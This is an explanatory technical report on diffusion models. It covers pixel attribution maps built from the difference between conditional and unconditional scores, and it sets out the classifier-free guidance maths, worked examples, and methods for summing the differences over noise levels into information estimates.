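# Pixel attribution from the difference between conditional and unconditional scores in diffusion models

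## What are conditional and unconditional scores, and what is a pixel attribution map?

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by removing noise. It learns to do this from pictures corrupted with random noise. To make a new picture, a user starts from pure noise and runs the network repeatedly until an image emerges. Most diffusion models also take a condition, such as the class label "malamute" or a written prompt, and many can run without one. These models can produce two outputs for the same noisy image, one with the condition and one without. The condition matters where the two outputs differ, and pixel attribution from score differences maps those parts of the image.

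The idea has no founding paper or agreed name. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, arrived at it by measuring how much information a caption carries about a photograph. Other researchers use versions of it to edit images, combine several models into one, or train segmentation systems using only image-level labels. These methods all use the same basic components, though the terms vary by field.

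### Adding noise and estimating it

The forward process is the recipe for corrupting an image. Take a clean image $x_0$, draw an array $e$ of the same size from a standard Gaussian distribution, and mix the two:

$$x_t = a_t x_0 + s_t e$$

The factor $a_t$ shrinks the image, $s_t$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $t$ indexes the noise level, from almost clean to almost pure noise. Different models use different schedules for $a_t$ and $s_t$, but Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* that all schedules of this form trace the same path, up to relabelling $t$ and rescaling the image.

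One common family keeps $a_t^2 + s_t^2 = 1$. Its noise levels are often expressed as the log signal-to-noise ratio, $\log(a_t^2/s_t^2)$. At 0, the image and the noise each have a weight of about 0.71. Ho and Salimans (2022) used values from −20 to 20 in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. At 20, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.00005, too little to notice, and at −20, the image is scaled by the same factor.

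The denoising network receives $x_t$ and the noise level, and outputs an estimate of $e$, called the noise prediction. Each training step draws an image, a noise level and some noise, measures the squared error of the estimate, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. The network cannot recover $e$ exactly, because many clean images could have produced the same noisy one. To minimize squared error, it should ideally output the average of $e$ over all those possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. Subtracting the noise prediction from the noisy image and undoing the shrinkage gives the denoised estimate, which is then an average of the possible clean images. This estimate is blurry when the noise is heavy and sharpens as the noise decreases.

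### The score and its conversions

The score is the gradient of the log probability density with respect to the image, $\nabla \log p_t(x_t)$, where $p_t(x_t)$ is the density of noisy images at noise level $t$. It has the same shape as the image and gives the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises the density fastest.

Nobody can write down the density of natural images, so it may seem odd that a network can learn its gradient. The noise is what makes it possible. Suppose for a moment that $x_0$ is known. Then $x_t$ follows a Gaussian distribution centred on $a_t x_0$, and the gradient of its log-density is $-(x_t - a_t x_0)/s_t^2$, which is just $-e/s_t$. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) takes this as the regression target that links noise prediction to the score. Averaging over all the clean images that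 could lie behind $x_t$ turns the left side into the score of the whole density, and the right side into the average noise, which is what the network estimates. With $\hat e$ for the noise prediction and $\hat x_0$ for the denoised estimate:

$$\text{score} = -\frac{\hat e}{s_t}, \qquad \hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - s_t \hat e}{a_t} = \frac{x_t + s_t^2 \cdot \text{score}}{a_t}$$

A developer can therefore train a network to output any one of the three and compute the others afterwards. For attribution, the useful consequence concerns differences. If the same network gives two outputs for the same $x_t$, the terms in $x_t$ cancel:

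$$\Delta\,\text{score} = -\frac{\Delta \hat e}{s_t} = \frac{a_t}{s_t^2}\,\Delta \hat x_0$$

At a single noise level, the three differences are the same picture at different overall scales, with the opposite sign for the noise prediction. The scale changes across noise levels. In the family with $a_t^2 + s_t^2 = 1$, the factor in front of $\Delta \hat x_0$ is about 55 at a log signal-to-noise ratio of 4 and about 0.14 at −4. Summing over noise levels therefore requires choosing one of the three differences, and that choice acts as a weighting of the levels.

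Some newer models output a fourth quantity, the velocity, which is the rate at which the noisy image changes along the path from image to noise. It can be converted to a score in the same way. With the schedule $a_t = 1 - t$, $s_t = t$, the score difference is $-(1-t)/t$ times the velocity difference.

The equivalence is exact for perfect predictions, but real networks make errors. *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a tutorial review, describes noise prediction as robust but weak at very low noise, and direct prediction of the clean target as excellent at low noise but unstable at high noise. Converting one prediction into another also carries over its errors, and dividing a noise prediction by a tiny $s_t$ magnifies them.

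### One network, two scores

A conditional model also takes a label or prompt $c$ as input. Its output corresponds to the conditional score, $\nabla \log p_t(x_t \mid c)$, where $p_t(x_t \mid c)$ is the density of noisy versions of images that match $c$. The unconditional score, $\nabla \log p_t(x_t)$, uses the density of noisy versions of all images.

Two separate networks could supply the two scores, but Ho and Salimans trained one network for both, mainly because this is simple to do. It adds one line to the training code and no parameters to the model. With some fixed probability, that line replaces the label with a null token, a special input that stands for "no label". In the earlier 2021 workshop version of *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, the null input was a vector of zeros. For text-to-image models it can be an empty caption, as *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion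 Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) explains.

This yields the right two scores because of the averaging described above. During training, the input "dog" appears only with pictures of dogs, so the network's best output for it is the average noise over clean dog pictures compatible with $x_t$. The null token appears with pictures of every kind, so the best output for it is the average over all compatible pictures. *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) explains that this requires the decision to drop a label to be independent of the image, the noise and the label itself. If a developer dropped labels more often from blurry photographs, for example, the average for the null token would give those photographs too much weight.

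A typical drop rate is 0.1. Ho and Salimans compared 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, at 64 by 64 pixels. They judged the generated images partly by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. With guidance, the best FID at each rate was 1.55, 1.62 and 1.91 respectively. The rate of 0.5 was consistently worse and the other two were about equal, so they concluded that the unconditional task needs only a small part of the network's capacity. An attribution map requires more accuracy than generating good images does, because an error in either output carries directly into the difference, and reading the difference pixel by pixel doesn't average errors out.

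A model doesn't need the null token if there are only a few classes and their frequencies are known. The density of all images is the sum of the class densities, weighted by class frequency, so the unconditional score follows from the conditional ones. This method requires one run of the network per class, so it can't be used for free-form prompts.

### What the two predictions are for: classifier-free guidance

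Developers did not start training models in this way for the sake of explanation. They wanted images that match the label more closely. In 2021 Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol had achieved this with a separate classifier, trained on noisy images, whose gradient steered the sampling. Classifier-free guidance is Ho and Salimans's way of getting a similar effect without that classifier. At every sampling step the program runs the network twice, with the label and with the null token, and combines the outputs:

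$$\tilde e = \hat e(x_t, c) + w\,\big[\hat e(x_t, c) - \hat e(x_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

The bracket is the score difference, up to the factor $-s_t$, and the weight $w$ amplifies it. If the scores were exact, this difference would also be the gradient of an implicit classifier, which would give a map built from it a meaning. Many papers write the same rule as $\hat e(x_t, \varnothing)$ plus a scale times the bracket. That scale equals $1 + w$, so no guidance corresponds to $w = 0$ but a scale of 1. People often confuse the two conventions when comparing reported settings.

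Amplification has a large effect on the images. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) cites the diffusion transformer DiT-XL/2, whose FID on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels falls from 9.62 without guidance to 2.27 at a scale of 1.5. Too much guidance makes the images less varied. In Ho and Salimans's 64-pixel model with a drop rate of 0.1, raising $w$ from 0 to 4 increased the Inception score, which is higher when a classifier can label the images with confidence, from 53.71 to 260.2. Over the same range, FID first improved from 1.8 to 1.55 and then worsened to 26.22.

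Guidance matters for attribution mainly because it made models that can compute both scores common. A guided sampler already computes the difference at every step, so mapping an image as it is generated takes almost no extra computation. For an existing photograph, the analyst first adds noise with the forward process and then runs the network twice on the result. The guidance weight $w$ does not appear in the score difference itself.

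### Pixels that are cells of a grid

Many image models work on a compressed version of the image instead of its pixels. A latent diffusion model compresses the image with an autoencoder, in which one network encodes the image as a smaller array and another decodes it. Noising and denoising happen in the smaller array, and both scores are computed there. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, encodes a 512 by 512 pixel image as a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers in each cell, so each cell corresponds to a block of roughly 8 by 8 pixels.

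Kong and colleagues worked this way with Stable Diffusion 2.1. They summed the channels' contributions within each cell and enlarged the result for display by bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between cell centres with weighted averages of the neighbouring values. The data contain no detail finer than a cell, so a smooth contour in such a heat map can come from the enlargement alone.

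### What an attribution map claims

An attribution map is an array that gives each pixel a number for its importance to a stated output. The claim that some pixels account for that output more than others is incomplete until the author names the output and what it is compared with. For score differences, the comparison is the reference condition: an empty prompt, another class, or the same prompt without one word. Older methods such as saliency maps, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad also assign numbers to pixels, but usually compute them from the gradient of an ordinary classifier.

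"Attribution" can refer to several questions about image models. One is which pixels matter to a label. To answer it, the analyst fixes the label, computes the score difference, and compares its size across the image. Another is which words in a prompt matter to a pixel. Here the analyst removes the words one at a time, computes a map for each, and compares the maps' values at that pixel. Both questions concern a trained model and a single image, and score differences can address both.

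Training-data attribution ranks training images by how much they matter to an output. The usual test is how the output would have differed if the developers had trained the model without some of those images. Two predictions from one trained network can't show this, so training-data attribution is outside the scope of this report.

Another way to link words to pixels is to read the network's attention weights, the internal numbers that govern how strongly each image location draws on each word. Kong and colleagues point out that this requires a particular architecture and access to the network's internals, whereas their maps need only the denoiser's outputs. They add that attention to a word does not imply that the final output depends on it.

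### The same noisy photograph, twice

Suppose a photograph shows a brown dog on a lawn. An analyst adds noise until the photograph and the noise have equal weight, which leaves a grainy image with a darker patch in the middle. She runs the network on this noisy image twice, once with the prompt "a dog" and once with an empty prompt, and converts both outputs to denoised estimates.

The two estimates are nearly the same on the lawn, because the noisy image already shows a broad green area that is likely to be grass with or without a dog. They differ around the patch, where the estimate under the empty prompt is an average over dogs, calves, tree stumps and piles of leaves, while the prompt "a dog" shifts it towards a muzzle and two dark eyes.

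In a model that works on pixels, with brightness on a scale from −1 to 1, a pixel at the edge of the muzzle might have a noisy value of 0.30 and denoised estimates of 0.10 with the empty prompt and 0.40 with "a dog". The corresponding noise predictions are about 0.32 and 0.02, and the score difference is about +0.42, so at this noise level the prompt pulls the pixel towards a brighter value. A pixel on the grass with an estimate of 0.35 for both prompts has a score difference of zero.

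Kong and colleagues made maps from photographs in COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. The high values tended to fall on fine details, such as an elephant's eyes, ears and tusks, rather than fill the object's whole outline. Pixels outside the object can also have high values, since a vapour trail, for example, helps to identify an airplane.

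## Why is the difference between the two scores a gradient?

In the dog photograph, the score difference at one pixel on the edge of the muzzle was about +0.42. This number is the difference between two outputs of a network, and by Bayes' rule it is also the rate at which the log probability of the prompt "a dog" would rise if that pixel of the noisy image became slightly brighter.

### The derivation from Bayes' rule

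Bayes' rule turns the density of images given a label into the probability of a label given an image. For noisy images at noise level $t$, it reads

$$p_t(c \mid x_t) = \frac{p(c)\, p_t(x_t \mid c)}{p_t(x_t)}$$

where $p(c)$ is the frequency of the label among all images. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum:

$$\log p_t(c \mid x_t) = \log p(c) + \log p_t(x_t \mid c) - \log p_t(x_t)$$

The last step is to take the gradient with respect to the pixels of $x_t$. The frequency of the label does not depend on the pixels, so its gradient is zero. The gradients of the other two terms are the conditional and unconditional scores:

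$$\nabla \log p_t(c \mid x_t) = \nabla \log p_t(x_t \mid c) - \nabla \log p_t(x_t)$$

The term $p(c)$ drops out, as *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (Zhao and Schwing, 2025) also notes in its derivation, so the map doesn't require it. This helps because nobody knows how often a caption like "a brown dog on a wet lawn" applies to images in general.

The conversions between scores, noise predictions and denoised estimates give the same gradient in terms of what a network actually outputs:

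$$\nabla \log p_t(c \mid x_t) = -\frac{\hat e(x_t, c) - \hat e(x_t, \varnothing)}{s_t} = \frac{a_t}{s_t^2}\,\big[\hat x_0(x_t, c) - \hat x_0(x_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

Because of the minus sign, brightening a pixel makes the prompt more probable where the prompt lowers the noise prediction.

The derivation requires both densities to describe the same collection of images. Training one network with a null token meets this requirement. If the conditional and unconditional scores came from two models trained on different photographs, their difference would also include whatever distinguishes the two collections.

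Zhao and Schwing question a related assumption in Dhariwal and Nichol's original derivation of classifier guidance, that the forward process adds noise in the same way whatever the label. To test the resulting formula, they used one-dimensional data from two classes, each a narrow Gaussian, centred at +1 and −1 in the first version and closer together in two others. They trained a conditional diffusion model and, separately, an unconditional model and a classifier, then generated 20,000 samples with each approach from the same starting noise. The two sets of samples differed during generation. This doesn't contradict the derivation above, because the standard forward process draws its noise independently of the label. The difference more likely comes from the trained networks, because when Zhao and Schwing replaced a nonlinear classifier with a linear one and changed nothing else, many samples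 meant for one class ended up in the other.

The reference condition need not be the empty prompt. Subtracting the score for a second label, $c'$, gives

$$\nabla \log p_t(x_t \mid c) - \nabla \log p_t(x_t \mid c') = \nabla \log \frac{p_t(c \mid x_t)}{p_t(c' \mid x_t)}$$

The difference between the scores for two labels is the gradient of the log odds between those labels. A map of "dog" against "cat" therefore measures a different quantity from a map of "dog" against no prompt, even for the same photograph.

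### The implicit classifier and its two forward passes

Ho and Salimans call $p_t(c \mid x_t)$, computed from the two densities in this way, an implicit classifier because no network outputs this probability. The two scores determine the slope of its logarithm at every noisy image, but not its value. An analyst who runs the network twice can therefore see which pixel changes would raise or lower the probability of "dog", but not whether that probability is 0.2 or 0.9.

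To get the same kind of gradient from an ordinary classifier, a program runs the network forward to compute the probability of the label, then applies the chain rule backward through each layer to the pixels. This backward stage, called back-propagation, requires access to the network's internals and memory for the intermediate results. A diffusion model needs only two forward passes. It is already trained to output the gradient of a log-density, so the program just subtracts one output from the other.

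Each forward pass can take a lot of compute, however. Ho and Salimans note that classifiers can be smaller and faster than generative models, so guidance with a separate classifier may run faster than guidance without one. But that classifier has to learn from noisy images, so a developer generally can't use one trained on clean photographs.

The implicit classifier may not be a good one. Ho and Salimans cite Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), who found that classifiers trained directly on labels generally outperform those derived from generative models, even on artificial data that the generative model describes exactly. The identity is also exact only for exact scores, so the difference between learned scores need not be the gradient of any classifier. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues, 2026) found that in a small ImageNet model, the difference was smaller than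 the model's own error below a noise standard deviation of about 3.

### Two readings of one number

An entry of the score difference can be read as the sensitivity of the label's log probability to one pixel. Suppose the score difference at the noisy muzzle pixel is 0.42. Raising that pixel by 0.01 and leaving the others unchanged raises the log probability of "a dog" by about 0.0042, so a probability of 0.500 becomes about 0.502. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this reading in *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation*, where they treat the gradient as the response of a label's probability to changes in one region of an image.

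We can also read the score difference as the label's influence on the model's prediction at that pixel. When the analyst keeps the noisy image fixed and changes the prompt, the denoised estimate at the muzzle rises by 0.30, which converts to the same score difference of 0.42.

The two readings agree because the pixels and the label are evidence for each other. If a brighter pixel makes "dog" more probable, then learning that the picture shows a dog must also make a brighter pixel more probable. Bayes' rule determines how the sizes of these two effects are related.

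The first reading is better for explaining a classification, but it only covers small changes to the noisy image, so it doesn't predict what would happen if someone painted over the muzzle. The second reading suits questions about generation and editing, since it shows what the prompt adds to what the model can already infer from the noisy image. If the animal is plainly visible despite the noise, the prompt adds little, and the map is weak even on the animal.

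### A four-pixel example

A four-pixel image is small enough to work out exactly. Suppose there are two equally common classes, + and −, with mean images $m = (2, 1, 0, 0)$ and $-m$. Within each class, the pixels vary independently with variance 1. The first pixel therefore separates the classes best, the second helps somewhat, and the other two don't help.

Now add noise with standard deviation $s$, without shrinking the image, so that $a_t = 1$. The noisy images of each class still follow a Gaussian distribution around the same mean, but with variance $1 + s^2$. The conditional score for class + is

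$$\nabla \log p_t(x_t \mid +) = -\frac{x_t - m}{1 + s^2}$$

For the unconditional score, let $p$ be the probability of class + given the noisy image. The two class means, weighted by their current probabilities, average to $pm - (1-p)m = (2p-1)m$, and this average takes the place of $m$:

$$\nabla \log p_t(x_t) = -\frac{x_t - (2p-1)m}{1+s^2}$$

Subtracting, the terms in $x_t$ cancel, which leaves

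$$\Delta\,\text{score} = \frac{2m}{1+s^2}\,(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-2\,m\cdot x_t/(1+s^2)\big)}$$

The pattern across the pixels is always proportional to $m$, so the first entry is twice the second, the last two are zero, and only the overall strength changes. The table gives values for a noisy image equal to $m$, a typical member of class +. The last two columns show only the first pixel.

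| Noise $s$ | Probability of + | Score difference, first two pixels | Difference in noise predictions | Difference in denoised estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99995 | 0.00018, 0.00009 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.013, 0.007 | −0.013 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.095, 0.048 | −0.19 | 0.38 |
| 2.6 | 0.784 | 0.111, 0.056 | −0.29 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.595 | 0.062, 0.031 | −0.31 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.019, 0.009 | −0.19 | 1.88 |

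Both readings can be checked at $s = 2$. Raising the first pixel by 0.1 increases the probability of class + from 0.881 to 0.889 and its logarithm by 0.0092, close to the 0.0095 expected from a gradient of 0.095. Conditioning the model on class + moves its denoised estimate for the first pixel from 1.62 to 2.00, and dividing that change of 0.38 by $s^2 = 4$ gives the same gradient, 0.095.

### Why the difference vanishes at low noise and fades at high noise

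Without noise, this image has a probability of 0.99995 of belonging to class +. A small change to the first pixel can't raise that by much, so the gradient is close to zero. This effect is called saturation. The pixel still matters, because changing it from 2 to −2 would cut the probability to about 0.0025. Other gradient-based attribution methods have the same problem.

Saturation also occurs with more than two classes. *Variational Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance* (2026) derives a formula for a mixture of Gaussian classes, in which the difference between the denoised estimates depends on the chosen class's mean minus the average of all class means, weighted by their current probabilities. The paper notes that the difference vanishes when the chosen class's mean equals this average, which happens once the class is certain. The formula also implies that a map for "husky" depends on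 which alternatives remain plausible. If the noisy image could only show a husky or a wolf, features common to both animals cancel.

At high noise, the score difference also becomes small, this time because the noisy image is weak evidence for either class. With $s = 10$, the noise is much larger than the gap between the class means, so the probability stays near 0.5, its value without any image, and a small change to one pixel hardly alters it. Liu and colleagues describe both limits for images in general: at low noise, the label can be identified reliably and small changes to the pixels should barely affect its probability, while at high noise, the probability returns to the label's overall frequency.

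Unlike the score difference, the difference between the denoised estimates at the first pixel keeps growing with the noise and approaches 2, because a very noisy image contains almost no usable information and the conditional estimate depends heavily on the label. The score difference shrinks at high noise only because converting the estimates to scores divides by $s^2$. Measuring the label's influence by the denoised estimates therefore gives the most weight to high noise levels, while using the scores gives more weight to intermediate levels.

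For this image, the score difference peaks at $s \approx 2.6$. In the formula above, the position of the peak grows roughly in proportion to the length of $m$, which sets how far apart the classes are. If 1,000 pixels each had a mean of +1 or −1 depending on the class, the peak would move to about $s = 40$. Liu and colleagues analysed such a two-class mixture for square images of $N$ by $N$ pixels and found that the noise level, relative to the image, at which the class becomes ambiguous grows in proportion to $N$. Larger images contain more pixels that carry the same evidence about the class, so saturation extends to much heavier noise than in the four-pixel image.

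A single noisy copy can also give a misleading strength. The table keeps the noisy image at $m$, but real noise would move it. If the clean image is $m$ and $s = 2$, a noise draw one standard deviation towards class − gives a first entry of about 0.36, and a draw one standard deviation in the other direction gives about 0.018, a twentieth as much.

The factor $1 - p$ also makes the difference largest when the label is improbable, so a strong map does not show that the label fits the image. For example, if the noisy image is $-m$, a typical member of the wrong class, the first entry for class + at $s = 2$ is 0.70, about seven times its value for a correct image.

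Using class − as the reference condition instead of no label removes the factor $1-p$. The difference becomes $2m/(1+s^2)$, which is (4, 2, 0, 0) without noise. In this example, the difference between the two classes therefore does not saturate, although it still shrinks at high noise.

### What the difference contains in trained models

In the four-pixel example the classes differ only in their means, but real classes also differ in how their pixels vary together. For instance, dogs appear in different positions from picture to picture, and a dog's two eyes move together. *Towards Understanding the Mechanisms of Classifier-Free Guidance* (Li, Wang and Qu, 2025) studies what the score difference contains when the classes differ in both respects.

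They began with a simplified model that treats the images of one class as a single Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_c$, and all images together as another with mean $\mu$. Each distribution has its own covariance, the table of how much every pixel varies and how pixels vary together. The best denoiser for Gaussian data is linear. It moves the noisy image towards the mean, and in any direction along which clean images have variance $v$, it keeps a share $v/(v+s^2)$ of the deviation from that mean. Writing this operation as a matrix, $F_c$ for the class and $F$ for all images, the score difference becomes

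$$\Delta\,\text{score} = \frac{1}{s^2}(I - F)(\mu_c - \mu) + \frac{1}{s^2}(F_c - F)(x_t - \mu_c)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves an image unchanged. The first term is the mean shift. It pushes the noisy image roughly from the average of all images towards the average of the class, with less force along directions in which images vary a lot anyway, such as overall brightness.

Li and colleagues split the second term in two, according to whether the class or the whole collection varies more along a given direction. They call these directions contrastive principal components. Where the class varies more, the term amplifies the noisy image's deviation from the class mean, which strengthens features specific to the class. Where images in general vary more, it shrinks the deviation, which suppresses generic features. When the class and the full collection share a direction, with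 variances $v_c$ and $v$, the multiplier on the deviation is

$$\frac{v_c - v}{(v_c + s^2)(v + s^2)}$$

so it is positive in the first case and negative in the second.

The mean shift does not contain $x_t$, so at a given noise level it is the same for every photograph. This part of an attribution map is therefore a template of the class and provides no information about the particular picture. Only the second term depends on the image. If dogs tend to be in the centre of the training photographs, the template can highlight the centre even when the dog in this picture is near the edge.

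Li and colleagues also give a reason to look at the difference rather than the conditional output alone. They generated images of various classes without guidance and used FID to compare pairs of classes. The generated classes were consistently more alike than the same classes in the training data, and images generated from the same starting noise shared much of their structure even when their labels differed. Guidance increased the separation between classes. Li and colleagues attribute the similarity to covariances that differ too little between classes, since the strongest directions of variation tend to describe generic properties such as the contrast between foreground and background. A conditional prediction contains this generic structure, and subtracting the unconditional prediction removes much of it.

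These results come from a linear model, but the networks people use are nonlinear. Li and colleagues report that guidance computed from the linear model resembles guidance in real diffusion models over a broad range of noise levels but diverges from it at low noise.

The four-pixel example shows why this might happen. A linear model replaces the two clusters with one broad Gaussian, centred at zero, with variance 6 along $m$ and 1 in every other direction. For a noisy image equal to $m$, its score difference is $m/(6+s^2)$. At $s = 10$ the first entry is 0.0189, and the exact value is 0.0188. At $s = 2$ the linear model gives 0.20 and the exact value is 0.095. Without noise, the values are 0.33 and 0.00018. The linear model's score difference doesn't saturate because the class never becomes certain under that model.

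For low noise, Li and colleagues propose replacing the fixed covariances with ones that depend on the noisy image. These covariances describe how the clean images compatible with that noisy image vary, and they are proportional to the denoiser's Jacobian, which records how each output pixel responds to each input pixel. In the poster *Towards Understanding the Mechanism of CFG*, Li, Wang and Qu say that guidance built from these covariances could have effects similar to actual guidance. They compare the images that guidance produces, and two score differences that lead to similar images can still disagree at individual pixels.

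## How are the differences added up over denoising steps into one map?

The score difference at a single noise level gives an unreliable map. In the four-pixel example, two ordinary draws of noise gave strengths that differed by a factor of twenty, and the strength also fell towards zero at both ends of the noise range. Researchers therefore compute the difference at many noise levels and combine the results. Different ways of combining them produce different maps.

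### The procedure

For an existing photograph, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose the photograph, the condition (say, "a dog") and the reference condition (say, an empty prompt). If the model works on a compressed grid, encode the photograph first.
2. Choose a set of noise levels. Published maps use roughly 50 to 200.
3. At each level, draw fresh Gaussian noise and mix it with the clean image.
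4. Run the network twice on this noisy image, once with the condition and once with the reference condition, and subtract one output from the other.
5. Turn the difference into a contribution for each pixel, for example by squaring it, and multiply it by a weight for the noise level.
6. Add up the contributions over the noise levels and over the colour or latent channels.
7. If the model works on a grid, enlarge the result to the size of the photograph.

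Both runs in step 4 must use the same noisy image. With two different draws of noise, the subtraction would mostly show how the draws differ.

Kong and colleagues drew log signal-to-noise ratios between −5 and 7 at random from a bell-shaped distribution centred on 1. This picks noise levels near the centre more often than those near the ends, so the program divides each contribution by the probability density of its level. The sum then approximates an integral with equal weight on all levels. Most of their maps use 100 levels, which requires 200 network runs.

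### Existing photographs and generated images

The noise levels in the procedure above are independent, so a program can process many of them in parallel. Another option is to record the differences while the model generates an image, but the steps then have to run in order because each noisy image comes from the previous step.

Adding fresh noise to a finished image gives a map of which parts relate to the prompt. A map added up over a generation run instead shows where the prompt changed the model's predictions as the image formed, including early changes that later steps may have overwritten. The guidance weight does not appear in the score difference, but it affects the generation-run map because it determines which noisy images the network receives.

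A generation run also has no known clean image or noise sample, so the analyst can compare the two predictions with each other but can't check during the run which is closer to the truth. One of Kong and colleagues' two formulas requires that check.

The two approaches can be combined by generating an image and then treating it like a photograph. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) did this with Stable Diffusion XL, a larger relative of Stable Diffusion. Bradley generated a finished image with guidance, added fresh noise to it, and compared single predictions at each noise level.

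### Signed, absolute and squared sums

The simplest way to combine the differences is to add them with their signs. In a pixel-based model, a positive total means the condition pulls the pixel towards a brighter value, and a negative total means a darker one. But contributions from different steps can cancel. If the condition raises a pixel by 0.3 at one noise level and lowers it by 0.3 at another, the total is zero, while a pixel raised by 0.1 at both levels gets 0.2. Contributions from different channels can cancel in the same way. In a latent model, the sign of a channel also has no simple visual meaning.

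Taking absolute values first prevents this. The two pixels then get 0.6 and 0.2. With squares they get 0.18 and 0.02, so squaring emphasizes large differences more. But both methods also add up the network's errors. On an irrelevant patch of sky, random errors of either sign tend to average out in a signed sum. Absolute and squared errors are never negative, so they leave a faint background that more samples won't remove.

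Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *MagicFusion*, used absolute values. Their map at one step of a generation run is

$$\Lambda = \text{Blur}\big(\,|\hat e(x_t, c) - \hat e(x_t, \varnothing)|\,\big)$$

where the blur smooths out isolated high values and spreads the response over neighbouring pixels. They call guidance "secretly a saliency indicator", having looked at guided noise predictions and found high values in the important regions. This was clearest at large guidance scales, from 10 to 100. A large scale makes the difference dominate the guided prediction and so makes it easier to see.

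Zhao and colleagues combined two models, such as a general one that draws a snowy forest and a specialist one that draws a particular Audi. At each denoising step, both models produce a map from the same noisy image. The program rescales each map to sum to 1, so that neither model can have the higher value at every pixel, and at each pixel uses the noise prediction of the model with the higher value. It computes new maps at the next step and never adds them up across steps, although they could be summed into a single map. When combining a cartoon model with a photographic one, Zhao and colleagues removed the blur, because the cartoon model mainly contributed the broad layout and the photographic model the fine detail.

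The heat maps in *C$^2$FG* (2026) show the base-2 logarithm of the conditional prediction divided by the unconditional one, for each pixel and channel, instead of their difference. This is a less suitable measure of importance because a pixel with conditional and unconditional noise predictions of 0.02 and 0.01 gets a value of 1, while a pixel with 1.5 and 1.2 gets only 0.3, even though its difference is thirty times as large. Ratios also don't convert between noise predictions and denoised estimates as differences do. For the dog's muzzle, the noise predictions of 0.02 and 0.32 give about −4, while the denoised estimates of 0.40 and 0.10 give +2.

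### Choosing units means choosing weights

Scores, noise predictions and denoised estimates give the same pattern at any single noise level, but they weight the levels differently in a sum. The table shows how much each of four noise levels contributes to a sum of squared differences for the first pixel of the four-pixel example, with the noisy image held at $m$.

| Units | $s=1$ | $s=2$ | $s=5$ | $s=10$ |
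|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1% | 67% | 29% | 3% |
| Noise prediction | 0% | 22% | 57% | 21% |
| Denoised estimate | 0% | 2% | 40% | 58% |

Two analysts with the same model and photograph could get quite different maps if one sums denoised estimates and the other sums scores. In real images, broad shapes tend to depend on high noise levels and fine texture on low ones, so the first map would favour shapes and the second would favour texture.

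The units do not matter if the weights compensate for them. Write $\gamma = a_t^2/s_t^2$ for the signal-to-noise ratio and $\lambda = \log\gamma$ for its logarithm. Then

$$\int |\Delta \hat e|^2\, d\lambda \;=\; \int |\Delta \hat x_0|^2\, d\gamma \;=\; \int s_t^2\,|\Delta\,\text{score}|^2\, d\lambda$$

Integrating squared noise differences uniformly over the log signal-to-noise ratio $\lambda$ gives the same total as integrating squared denoised differences uniformly over the ratio itself. *MINDE* (2023), a method for estimating mutual information with diffusion models, uses the same weighting in another form. Its training loss multiplies the squared noise error by $g_t^2/s_t^2$, where $g_t$ sets how fast the forward process adds noise. This factor times the length of a short time step equals the size of the change in $\lambda$ over that step.

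There is a reason to prefer this weighting over others: it turns the sum into a quantity of information.

### From denoising errors to information

If a caption fits a photograph, knowing the caption should help the network remove noise from it. Kong and colleagues show that this improvement, added up over all noise levels, equals the change in the photograph's log probability density:

$$\log p(x_0 \mid c) - \log p(x_0)$$

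By Bayes' rule, this is also how much the photograph raises the log probability of the caption. It is the usual definition of pointwise information, and its average over all pairs of images and captions is their mutual information.

The derivation can start from the same comparison on noisy images. For one photograph $x_0$, define

$$G(\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_e\big[\log p_t(x_t \mid c) - \log p_t(x_t)\big]$$

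where $\mathbb{E}_e$ is the average over draws of noise. At $\gamma = 0$ the noisy image contains only noise, the caption makes no difference to its density, and $G$ is zero. As $\gamma$ grows, the noise disappears and $G$ approaches the quantity we want. It remains to find how fast $G$ grows.

The growth rate comes from a result that Guo, Shamai and Verdú proved in 2005. Its pointwise form uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, to measure how easily one can tell noisy versions of $x_0$ apart from noisy versions of images in general. As the signal-to-noise ratio increases, this divergence grows at a rate equal to half the expected squared error of the best denoised estimate. More signal therefore adds a lot to the divergence when the denoiser's errors are still large, and nothing when it already recovers $x_0$ perfectly.

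This applies to the density of all images and also to the density of images that match $c$. $G$ is the first divergence minus the second, so

$$\frac{dG}{d\gamma} = \frac12\,\mathbb{E}_e\Big[|x_0 - \hat x_0(x_t, \varnothing)|^2 - |x_0 - \hat x_0(x_t, c)|^2\Big]$$

Integrating over $\gamma$ and converting to noise predictions gives

$$\log p(x_0 \mid c) - \log p(x_0) = \frac12 \int \mathbb{E}_e\Big[|e - \hat e(x_t, \varnothing)|^2 - |e - \hat e(x_t, c)|^2\Big]\, d\lambda$$

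Kong and colleagues use a slightly longer derivation that compares each density with a Gaussian. It also gives the log-density itself, up to a constant that cancels in the difference.

The squared error of an image is the sum of the squared errors of its pixels, so the formula splits into one term per pixel. For pixel $j$, the standard estimator is

$$i^s_j = \frac12 \int \mathbb{E}_e\Big[(e - \hat e(x_t, \varnothing))_j^2 - (e - \hat e(x_t, c))_j^2\Big]\, d\lambda$$

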